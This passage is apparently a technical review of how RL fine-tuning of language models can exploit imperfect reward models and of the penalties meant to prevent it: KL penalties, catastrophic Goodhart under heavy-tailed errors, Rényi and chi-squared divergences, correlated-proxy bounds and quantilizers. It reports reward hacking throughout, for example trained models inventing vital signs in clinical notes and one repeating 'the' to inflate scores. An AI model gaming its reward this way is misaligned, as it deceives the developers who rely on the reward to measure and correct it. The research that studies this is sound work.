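Dandapanthula and colleagues instead sample from a distribution they call the envelope, which weights each response by the highest probability the optimized model would give it under any plausible correction of the judge. Half of the envelope's samples were wrong answers, and 256 labels brought the error rate down to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model.

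Their theory bounds the loss from optimizing a corrected judge by the product of 1/(2β), the variance of the judge's remaining error on the labelled distribution, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is large when the optimized model favours responses that the labelled distribution seldom includes, so poorly placed labels loosen the bound, as does a smaller β. The envelope minimizes the worst-case coverage factor, assuming the true reward is reasonably close to the judge's.

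A second experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge rewarded complete documentation, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. When the developers revised the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes from the base model, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% over training. When they used eight notes from the envelope instead, the share fell to 1.0%. Another language model, not a physician, supplied the reference scores, so the experiment shows that the method recovers that model's judgements, not that the notes are clinically accurate.

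### A posterior from false evidence

A Bayesian posterior is only as good as its likelihood. On the hard prompt, the verifier's approval multiplies the odds of a correct answer and a hack by the same factor, although the developer wants only the correct answer. Conditioning on approval raises the chance of a correct answer from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. That is the right update given approval, but the developer wanted to condition on correctness, and more careful inference cannot fix the mismatch. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that models can exploit a reward model's errors and that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

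Treating the reward as uncertain does not make the update more cautious either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives that when the same Bayesian update averages over an uncertain reward, the effective reward is β ln E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the average reward. A response that is equally likely to deserve 0 or 1 counts as 0.62 at β = 1 and as 0.93 at β = 0.1. If the penalty is taken literally as Bayesian inference, the update therefore favours responses whose quality is in doubt, and a developer who wants the model to avoid them has to add that preference separately.

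Training may also fail to reach the posterior. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policies at which GRPO stabilizes, ignoring the clipping of large updates, and shows that they are not exponential tilts. With two possible answers and very large groups, the better-rewarded answer ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however rare it was under the base policy. At β = 1 and a one-point difference in reward, the exponential tilt would raise a one-in-a-million answer to 2.7 in a million, while GRPO's stable policy gives it at least 50%.

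The gap arises because dividing by the standard deviation weakens the effective penalty as a policy concentrates on one answer, and because GRPO's penalty in effect measures the divergence with the two policies swapped. On the hard prompt at β = 0.1, GRPO's stable policy would therefore hack about 98% of the time, compared with 95% for the tilt. Responses with equal rewards still keep the relative odds they had under the base model.

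Even the right objective helps only with responses that are sampled during training. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, developers update the policy repeatedly on its own samples rather than enumerating responses to compute the exact optimum. On the hard prompt, 6,400 samples from the base policy would contain about six hacks and most likely no correct answer. Training would start reinforcing the hack immediately, but could not reinforce the correct answer until it was sampled. Hacks would therefore become more common, while the posterior's 950-fold increase in correct answers might never happen.

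## When heavy-tailed reward errors defeat the KL penalty

The exponential tilt is a valid policy only if its normalizing total, Z = E[exp(r/β)], is finite. An upper limit on the reward guarantees this. But if extreme proxy rewards are too common under the base policy, Z is infinite at every β and the penalized objective has no optimum. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence, while their true reward is no higher than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

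### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward U as the true reward V plus an error X:

U = V + X.

The distribution of a random variable U is heavy-tailed if e^(ax) × P(U > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive a. This means the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution. All other distributions are light-tailed.

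Suppose P(U > x) = x^−3 for x above 1. A reward above 20 is then only 8 times rarer than a reward above 10. It would be about 22,000 times rarer if P(U > x) were e^−x, and more than 10^65 times rarer under a standard normal distribution. Power laws like x^−3 and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed. The exponential distribution is on the border and counts as light-tailed.

### Buying a large gain with almost no divergence

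Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Suppose we raise the total probability of all outcomes above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down the probabilities of the other outcomes to compensate. Each outcome above t is worth more than t, so together they contribute more than c to the mean, however large t is. As t increases, their total probability falls, and the new distribution's KL divergence from the original shrinks to zero.

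With the x^−3 tail and c = 10, the numbers are as follows.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, before | Probability above t, after | Rise in the mean | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10^12 | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

The rise is about 15 instead of 10 because the average outcome above t is 1.5t. The original distribution has a standard deviation of only 0.87. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of 15²/2 = 112.5 nats.

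The constant c can also be arbitrarily large. With c = 1,000 and t = 100 million, the mean rises by 1,500 with a KL divergence of 0.0004 nats.

The exponential tail is the dividing line because the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(U > t)). If P(U > t) = e^(−at), the logarithm is at, and the divergence approaches ac nats. Under a normal tail, the logarithm grows like t², so the divergence increases with t. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero.

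### From rewards to tokens

A language model controls the probabilities of tokens, and only indirectly those of rewards. Theorem 3 carries the construction over to it.

1. Multiply the probability of every response that scores above t by one factor, and the probability of every other response by another, so that the high-scoring group has a total probability of c/t.
2. Responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence between the new and old distributions over responses therefore equals the divergence between the two reward distributions, which is tiny.
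3. Set the probability of each next token to its frequency among the reweighted responses that begin with the same text. Multiplying these token probabilities together reproduces the reweighted distribution exactly.
4. The token-level divergences add up to the same total, so a penalty on tokens is tiny as well.

The proof assumes that adding a token always has the same effect on the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold in ordinary RLHF, but the first fails for an agent that gets unpredictable results from its tools.

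Such a policy would be hard to spot. At t = 10,000, all but one in every 1,000 responses look just like the base policy's, so a developer who read a few hundred would probably notice nothing.

### Why the true reward stays where it was

The construction greatly increases the proxy reward without constraining the true reward, V. Theorem 2 shows that if V is light-tailed under the base policy, the largest possible increase in its mean goes to zero as the KL divergence does. The proxy gains 15 points at both 0.02 and 0.0003 nats, while the mean of a normally distributed V can rise by at most √(2 KL) standard deviations, which is 0.2 at 0.02 nats and 0.024 at 0.0003 nats.

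The argument so far assumes nothing about how error and true reward are related. But the definition of light tails concerns only high values, so in general the argument rules out a gain in true reward but not a loss. If true reward also had a heavy tail of very low values, the same construction applied to that tail would lower the average true reward without limit, again with almost no KL divergence.

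When the true reward is bounded, or light-tailed in both directions, a small KL divergence still keeps the average true reward close to the base policy's. The penalty therefore still limits the harm, but it gives no reason to believe that a rise in proxy reward reflects any improvement.

### Light tails help if the error is independent

Theorem 4 is the positive counterpart. If the true reward V and the error X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected true reward should go to infinity as β goes to zero. In the abstract, Kwa and colleagues attribute this to light-tailed error alone. But the result also requires the error to be independent of the true reward, which they state in the introduction and discussion but omit from the theorem's formal statement.

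The printed proof does not establish the result either. It splits responses at the median proxy reward and bounds the mean of V from below by the sum of two terms, one of which is half the mean of V. The proof then assumes this term is infinite, which is equivalent to assuming the result.

The KL penalty works if the error X is independent of the true reward V and the tails are slightly lighter. The tilt multiplies each response's weight by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, V ends up with its own distribution tilted by exp(V/β), as if there were no error. As β falls, the mean of V rises towards V's upper limit, or without bound if V has no limit. The error also rises and uses up KL divergence, but this doesn't reduce V.

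The repair needs E[exp(X/β)] and E[exp(V/β)] to be finite at every β, which light tails alone don't guarantee. Suppose the true reward V is standard normal and the error X is exponential, with P(X > x) = e^−x for x ≥ 0. At β = 1.1, the mean true reward is 0.91 and the mean error is 11. At β = 1.01, they are 0.99 and 101. As β falls toward 1, the mean proxy reward grows without bound while the mean true reward approaches 1, even though the error is technically light-tailed and independent of the true reward. At β = 1 and below, there is no optimum.

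Theorems 5 and 6 replace the penalty with a cruder form of optimization that samples from the base policy and keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds t. Both theorems assume independence outright.

- In Theorem 5, X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed: when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge. V has a finite mean, and its tail is lighter than X's by a factor of more than t. As t increases, the mean of V among the selected responses returns to its original value.
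- In Theorem 6, an error above t + 1 becomes vanishingly rare compared with an error above t. V has a finite mean and no upper limit. As t increases, the mean of V among the selected responses goes to infinity.

The tail of the error distribution determines how responses reach very high scores. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 5 is 110 times rarer than an error above 4, so an extra point of true reward makes a response much more likely to pass a high threshold. With an x^−3 tail, an error above 10,001 is only 0.03% rarer than one above 10,000. An extra point of true reward then hardly matters, and nearly every response that passes the threshold does so because its error X happened to be large.

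This failure can occur even when the KL divergence is large. Keeping only outcomes above 10,000 from the x^−3 distribution gives a KL divergence of ln(10^12), or 27.6 nats, and a large threshold t still selects for error alone.

Kwa and colleagues simulated the effect by drawing up to 65,536 samples and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. They gave the true reward a standard deviation of 2 and, where possible, the error a standard deviation of 1, so that most of the variation came from the true reward. With normal errors, the true reward of the chosen sample rose steadily with more samples. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it typically peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never noticeably improved the true reward.

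### Light-tailed errors that depend on the true reward

Independence is a strong assumption, and a footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example of what can go wrong without it. The true reward V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of true reward, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet the highest proxy scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses, because only they can have a large error.

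The footnote says the mean true reward tends to 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because among the responses that can have errors, those with V close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high proxy reward. Either way, the true reward stops improving, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit. As β goes to zero, the mean true reward at the KL-penalized optimum tends to the same limit.

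If the errors in the example instead occur only when V is between −2 and −1, strong optimization drives the mean true reward to −1, below the base policy's 0. Optimization can therefore reduce true reward even when the tails are light.

Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under heavy optimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Responses with a large error may have features that raise the reward model's score but that people don't like. Kwa and colleagues also consider it possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open ones too.

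### Measuring the tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: a small one from OpenAssistant, built on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia, and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They could measure only the proxy reward and not its error, but a light-tailed sum makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely. (It would require the error and the true reward to have extremes that cancel.)

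They had the models score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 texts by Llama 2 7B-chat, each up to 133 tokens long. Among other tools, they used the Hill estimator, which estimates the tail index from the largest observations. A tail of x^−3 has an index of 1/3, and the estimate should settle near that value as the number of observations counted as the tail varies.

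The small model's scores on random tokens were close to normal. Starling's scores on Llama's texts were also close to normal, and their Hill estimate did not settle at any value. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. Their Hill estimate was about 0.20 in the upper part of the range, which at face value means a tail of roughly x^−5, but it fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the results on Llama's texts because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than a random-token generator.

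The theorem depends on responses too rare to appear in a sample, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences directly, using gradients to decide which tokens to swap. The best sequence scored about 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's texts, and had a log probability of −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 points of reward. With the same KL divergence, a developer could keep only the best-scoring response in every 630,000.

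Making that sequence certain would gain 2.57 points for 1,340 nats, or 0.002 points per nat, so a penalty with β above 0.002 would outweigh the gain. In the x^−3 example at t = 10,000, the gain is about 750 points per nat. However, one search cannot rule out a better sequence, because there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

### Later evidence

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit an explicit tail model or check systematically whether their estimates were stable. Zhou's own test, on the toxicity of text from four open-weight models, shows how easily such estimates mislead:

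- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.
- The toxicity classifier's scores cannot exceed 1. When many scores crowded against that limit, the fitted tail index came out at 0.9 or more, which is extremely heavy. After a transformation that removed the limit, it was close to zero or slightly negative.
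- One pair of models appeared to differ at one of five thresholds and at none of the others.

Starling's raw scores have no such upper limit, so the second problem does not affect the 2024 measurements. Zhou considers their conclusion that the tails are light consistent with the corrected results. The third problem is a reason to give the 0.20 little weight.

More recent reward models also look light-tailed. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the top fifth of a Skywork reward model's scores followed a normal curve in nine further examples from competition mathematics, even though the rest of the scores did not. (Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, do describe some rewards as heavy-tailed, but they scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and mean that many responses score near the maximum. That is almost the opposite of rare,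 enormous scores.)

Dependence looks like the more pressing problem. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers usually had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When they do, and both sets of scores are normally distributed, the very highest scores mostly belong to wrong answers, so choosing the top-scoring response improves accuracy with a few samples but ruins it with many.

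The same holds for the exponential tilt. Suppose the base policy is right half the time, and its correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while its wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.4. Accuracy under the optimal policy peaks at 63% when β is about 0.96, then falls to 50% at β = 0.48 and 2.5% at β = 0.25, even though neither score distribution is heavy-tailed. Yano and colleagues studied selection among samples, not training, so their measurements show that the conditions for this decline are common, but not that it occurs in KL-penalized training.

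### Finite outputs and bounded rewards

Strictly speaking, no language model can have a heavy-tailed reward, because a model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues reply that what matters is whether rewards get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range they cover. This seems right, since the first two rows of the table would hardly change if the x^−3 tail stopped at a reward of 100 million. But the objection does make the result a matter of degree, which depends on how much reward the best hack offers per nat of KL divergence.

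The objection holds completely for pass-or-fail rewards. A verifier's reward lies between 0 and 1, so a hack that appears in one response in 100,000 can add at most 0.00001 to the average, and a limit on KL divergence bounds the total gain. RLVR with this reward therefore cannot suffer catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense, though wrong answers that the verifier accepts can still become dominant at larger divergences.

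Kwa and colleagues warn against squashing the *average* reward into a bounded range. In the x^−3 example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has an average proxy reward above 15, which a sigmoid function turns into more than 0.999999. Improving the other responses would then add almost nothing to the squashed reward, and any improvement would increase the KL penalty. Squashing each response's reward before averaging avoids this problem.

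However, clipping individual rewards can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Suppose a strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the remaining day. Its true average is −9.01 a day, but if the developer clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the average appears to be 0.98. Clipping is safer where extreme scores carry no real information, such as when a reward model scores answers and there is no reason to rate any of them a million times better than another.

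### Whether training would find these policies

Theorems 1 and 3 show that bad policies exist, but not whether training reaches them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think that with a fixed β, proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too.

Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that holds KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. In a toy model, training can adjust the quality of ordinary responses, the frequency of hacks and the severity of hacks, but with KL fixed, more of one means less of another. If a hack scores a million and appears once in 1,000 responses, making it 1% more frequent adds 10 points to the average, so training would favor that change even if it lowered ordinary quality by several points. Kwa and colleagues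 present this as a likely outcome, not a theorem.

Sampling is an obstacle to the most extreme versions of this failure. In the x^−3 example, the base policy produces a reward above 10,000 once in a trillion samples, so training would almost certainly never encounter one. The highest reward in a million samples would be around 100. But the table's first row shows that rewards of that size are enough for a gain of 15 points at a KL divergence of about one nat.

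Training can also reach extreme rewards in small steps. Kwa and colleagues showed this by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and formed the proxy reward by adding an artificial, heavy-tailed error that grew with the number of times the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Each additional "the" raised the score, so the model could reach extreme rewards without first sampling a rare, high-scoring response. The researchers built the error to be exploitable and did not clip rewards, which they say would have prevented the result.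 The run shows that a KL target does not stop such an error from taking over, but it does not show that natural reward models contain one.

### Penalizing large probability ratios

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, keep the penalty but replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = ln( E[ (π(y)/π₀(y))^α ] ) / (α − 1), with y drawn from the base policy π₀.

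The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and it never decreases as α rises. At α = 2 it is a rescaled version of the chi-squared divergence. Because it raises the probability ratio to a power, it is large when the trained policy makes a very rare response many times more likely, even if the policy still seldom gives that response. In the x^−3 example, moving t from 10,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the KL divergence from 0.02 to 0.0003 nats, but raises the Rényi divergence of order 2 from 13.8 to 18.4.

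A Rényi limit also changes the shape of the optimal policy. When the policy reaches that limit, it weights each response by (r − s)^(1/(α−1)), where s is a threshold reward, and never gives responses that score below s. At α = 2, a response 1,000 points above the threshold gets 1,000 times the weight of a response one point above it, compared with e^999 times under a KL penalty with β = 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the gain in proxy reward is finite under any limit on the Rényi divergence if the tail is no heavier than exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. That covers many heavy-tailed distributions but no power laws. For the x^−3 tail, a simpler argument at α = 2 uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the gain is at most the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy times √(e^D − 1), where D is the Rényi divergence. A divergence of one nat therefore allows a gain of at most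 1.1 points. With a tail of x^−1.5, the standard deviation is infinite and Theorem 1's construction defeats the α = 2 penalty too, so a developer would need an α above 3.

These results bound the proxy reward but not the loss of true reward, so a finite gain in proxy reward could still consist entirely of error. The bound that Zhang and colleagues prove is also loose when the KL divergence is small, since it does not fall to zero when the divergence does.

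In their experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against a small reward model and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They accept that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tail heavier by raising the absolute value of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. At the eighth power, for example, rewards of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561.

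With a KL penalty and these transformed rewards, the proxy reward kept rising as the policy moved away from the base model, while the larger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the larger model's score rose and levelled off. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they instead added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards, and when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

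Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 throughout, which favours the Rényi penalties. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same β constrains the policy at least as tightly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape. A KL run with a larger β would help to separate the two effects.

Standard GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, which also complicates the link to Theorem 1. In a group of eight responses, no reward can be more than √7 (about 2.6) standard deviations above the average, however large its raw value. An outlier can still make the differences among the other seven responses negligible, but making it more extreme barely raises its normalized reward, whereas in Theorem 1 the whole gain comes from how extreme the rarest outcomes are.

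## Guarantees from correlated proxies and stricter penalties

A Rényi penalty can limit how far the proxy reward rises, but limiting the loss of true reward requires an assumption about how the two rewards are related. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume only that the two rewards are correlated on the base policy's behaviour. They settle for a weaker goal than unhackability, which is that the trained policy should never do worse than the base policy.

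### Hacking as doing worse than the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that aren't reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Using the base policy as the threshold means that a mediocre result counts as hacking only if the developer would have been better off not training at all.

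One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But a car optimized for average speed parks on the on-ramp, so the highway traffic flows fast and the cars behind it wait forever. The proxy's error on this behavior can be arbitrarily large with little effect on the correlation, because human drivers almost never do it.

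In the easier bluffing example, where the base policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time, the correlation r is 0.5. The proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense but not in the new sense, because the policy that maximizes it always answers correctly. On the harder question, where only 2% of the base policy's answers are correct, the correlation is −0.69, so the reward model does not qualify as a proxy and the theory provides no guarantee.

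### Deriving the bound

Shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy π₀. Call the results T (true) and P (proxy), and split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder:

P = rT + W.

Under the base policy, W has mean 0, is uncorrelated with T and has variance 1 − r². For a trained policy π, taking averages gives

E_π[P] = r E_π[T] + E_π[W].

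The danger is that training raises P by raising W. How far W can move depends on the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y).

Since W averages zero under π₀, its average under π is Σ (π(y) − π₀(y)) W(y). Writing each term as √π₀ W times (π − π₀)/√π₀ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this sum is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Rearranging,

E_π[T] ≥ (1/r) × ( E_π[P] − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

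This is Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues. The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The theorem also requires that π never do anything the base policy gives zero probability, which always holds for a softmax model.

In the easier bluffing example, the KL-penalized optimum at β = 1 has a χ² of 0.53. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.12 points of true reward, and the actual gain is 0.42. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case over every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy:

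E_π[T] ≥ r E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E_π[P]²).

This bound is tighter because the same change of policy must account for both the rise in P and the shift in W. In the example, it guarantees 0.15 points. Both bounds become positive when the proxy's gain exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ².

The bound suggests training on the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). Any policy that scores higher on this objective than the base policy also has a higher true reward. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee this, because its slope is zero at the base policy, so a small enough harmful step can raise the objective at any β. The square root of χ² instead grows in proportion to the step. Moving probability δ from admissions to bluffs adds δ to the proxy reward and 1.73δ to the new penalty, so the step lowers the objective however small it is.

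### What chi-squared adds to KL

The derivation used only the variance of W, but a bound based on KL divergence also requires information about W's tails. Suppose W equals a million on a kind of response that the base policy gives once in a trillion times, and zero on everything else, so its standard deviation is 1. Raising the probability of such responses to 0.1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats but shifts the average of W by 1,000. The χ² divergence of the same change is a million, whose square root is 1,000, so the χ² bound holds with equality.

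If W is known to be normally distributed, KL regularization works well enough, because the mean of W can shift by at most √(2 KL) standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues write that KL regularization lacks theoretical guarantees. This is true if, like them, we assume only that the proxy and true reward are correlated.

Because its assumption is weaker, the theorem gives an informative guarantee for light fine-tuning but mostly not for runs that move many nats from the base policy. χ² is never less than e^KL − 1, so a policy 8 nats from its base has a √χ² of at least 54.6. With r = 0.9, the theorem then guarantees an improvement only if the proxy has risen by 24 standard deviations, but a normally distributed proxy can rise by at most 4 at that divergence. At half a nat, the exponential tilt raises such a proxy by one standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.65 is enough to guarantee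 an improvement.

Huang and colleagues made a related case against KL in 2024 for offline alignment, where a developer trains on a fixed set of preference comparisons. A reward model fit to these comparisons can have a small average error on the base policy's responses, but a KL penalty does not stop training from shifting the policy toward responses where the error is large. If the root-mean-square error under the base policy is ε, the average error under π is at most ε√(1 + χ²), again by Cauchy–Schwarz. As with W, a limit on KL gives no such bound from ε alone, because a huge error on a very rare response adds little to ε. Their work is mainly theoretical and uses a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

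### Visits, actions and whole responses

In an environment with many steps, the divergence in Theorem 5.1 compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which are visit counts rescaled to add up to 1. RLHF software instead compares their action probabilities in each state. Policies with similar action probabilities can have very different occupancy measures. In a blood-glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that was close to the base policy at each step. It gave slightly less insulin because the proxy counted insulin's cost, and the simulated patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

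They also prove that no penalty on action probabilities, averaged over steps, can guarantee an improvement. This covers all f-divergences, including KL and χ², with any scaling. The proof uses an environment with a good state and a bad state, where the proxy scores the bad state higher and the agent can move only from good to bad. For example, the base policy might leave the good state with probability 1% per step and the trained policy with probability 2%, with a discount factor of 0.99. The KL divergence in the good state is then only 0.004 nats per step, but that state's share of visits to the two states falls from a half to a third. With a discount factor closer to 1 and proportionally slower exits, the per-step divergence shrinks towards zero while the harm stays about the same.

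The averaging fails here. By the data-processing inequality, the total KL over an episode is at least as large as the KL between the visit distributions, which is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' advice to monitor the total.

A language model that receives a prompt and answers once cannot influence which prompts arrive, so the divergence between visits equals the divergence between response probabilities, averaged over prompts. This remains true for KL if each token counts as an action, but not for χ², because probability ratios multiply along a response. If every token independently contributes a χ² of 0.01, a response of 1,000 tokens has a χ² of 1.01^1000 − 1, or about 21,000, whereas adding up the per-token values would give 10.

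The distinction matters again for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, as Laidlaw and colleagues expected. A developer could still compute the divergence over whole trajectories from the agent's own probabilities, because the environment's probabilities cancel. The result is a safe overestimate, but it also penalizes an agent for reaching an ordinary state by an unusual route.

### The experiments

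To penalize visits in practice, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The network's output estimates the log ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures, and they subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the reward. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

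| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

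Without a penalty, every policy hacked. Much of the later improvement comes from penalizing visits rather than from χ² itself. A KL penalty on visits reached −48.9 in the glucose simulator, and a KL penalty on visited states alone did best in the pandemic simulator, at −10.24. A one-shot language model doesn't benefit from penalizing visits, and the gap between the KL and χ² penalties in the RLHF row is small.

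In the RLHF experiment, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The χ² penalty was easier to tune. It beat the base policy at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas the KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the χ² model won 52.8% of comparisons against the base model for the median seed and at least 52.0% for every seed. With KL, the median was 51.5%, but in one seed the policy hacked the proxy and won only 11.9%.

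These runs do not quite test the theorem. The RLHF code penalized χ² rather than its square root, so its penalty is flat at the base policy, like KL. In the other environments, the researchers had to clip the penalty to keep training stable, and they dropped the most extreme 1% of values in each tail when estimating χ², which is supposed to capture those extreme ratios. The researchers also chose the best coefficients by true reward, which a developer normally can't see.

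### Capping the probability ratio

A stricter option is to forbid the trained policy from making any response more than C times as likely as it was under the base policy. The expected value of any non-negative harm h then grows at most C-fold, because

E_π[h] = Σ π(y) h(y) ≤ C Σ π₀(y) h(y) = C E_π₀[h].

Nobody has to know what the harm is, how heavy its tail is or how it relates to the proxy.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers work this way. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, choosing from the top 10% makes the expected cost at most ten times the base policy's, and no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better. Sampling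 ten responses and keeping the highest-scoring one also makes no response more than ten times as likely.

Choosing from the top tenth gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and a χ² divergence of 9. The next table shows how common a hack could become under three limits, each just loose enough to allow that choice.

| Limit | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in a million | Base rate 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
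| KL of 2.3 nats | 43% | 20% | 13% |
| χ² of 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 0.009% |
| Ratio cap of 10 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |

The cap limits rare skills just as much. With a cap of 10, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts could not exceed a 1% success rate, and going from 1% to 90% requires a cap of at least 90. The cap also has to apply to the whole response, since a cap of 1.01 on each token would allow a 21,000-fold increase over 1,000 tokens. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that everything depends on the base distribution.

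*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines proxies that can miss benefits as well as harms. If the missed benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer's guarantee disappears. For example, the top tenth of actions by proxy score might each hide a harm of 900, while the rest each hide a benefit of 100. These cancel out on average under the base policy, but a quantilizer that samples only from the top tenth causes a hidden harm of 900 every time.

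Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three games. The quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the proxy, all of which gamed the proxy. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two games. In the third, only the quantilizer with the strictest selection, the top 1%, did clearly better than imitation. The exact guarantee did not apply because each quantilizer was a network fitted to a limited set of demonstrations.

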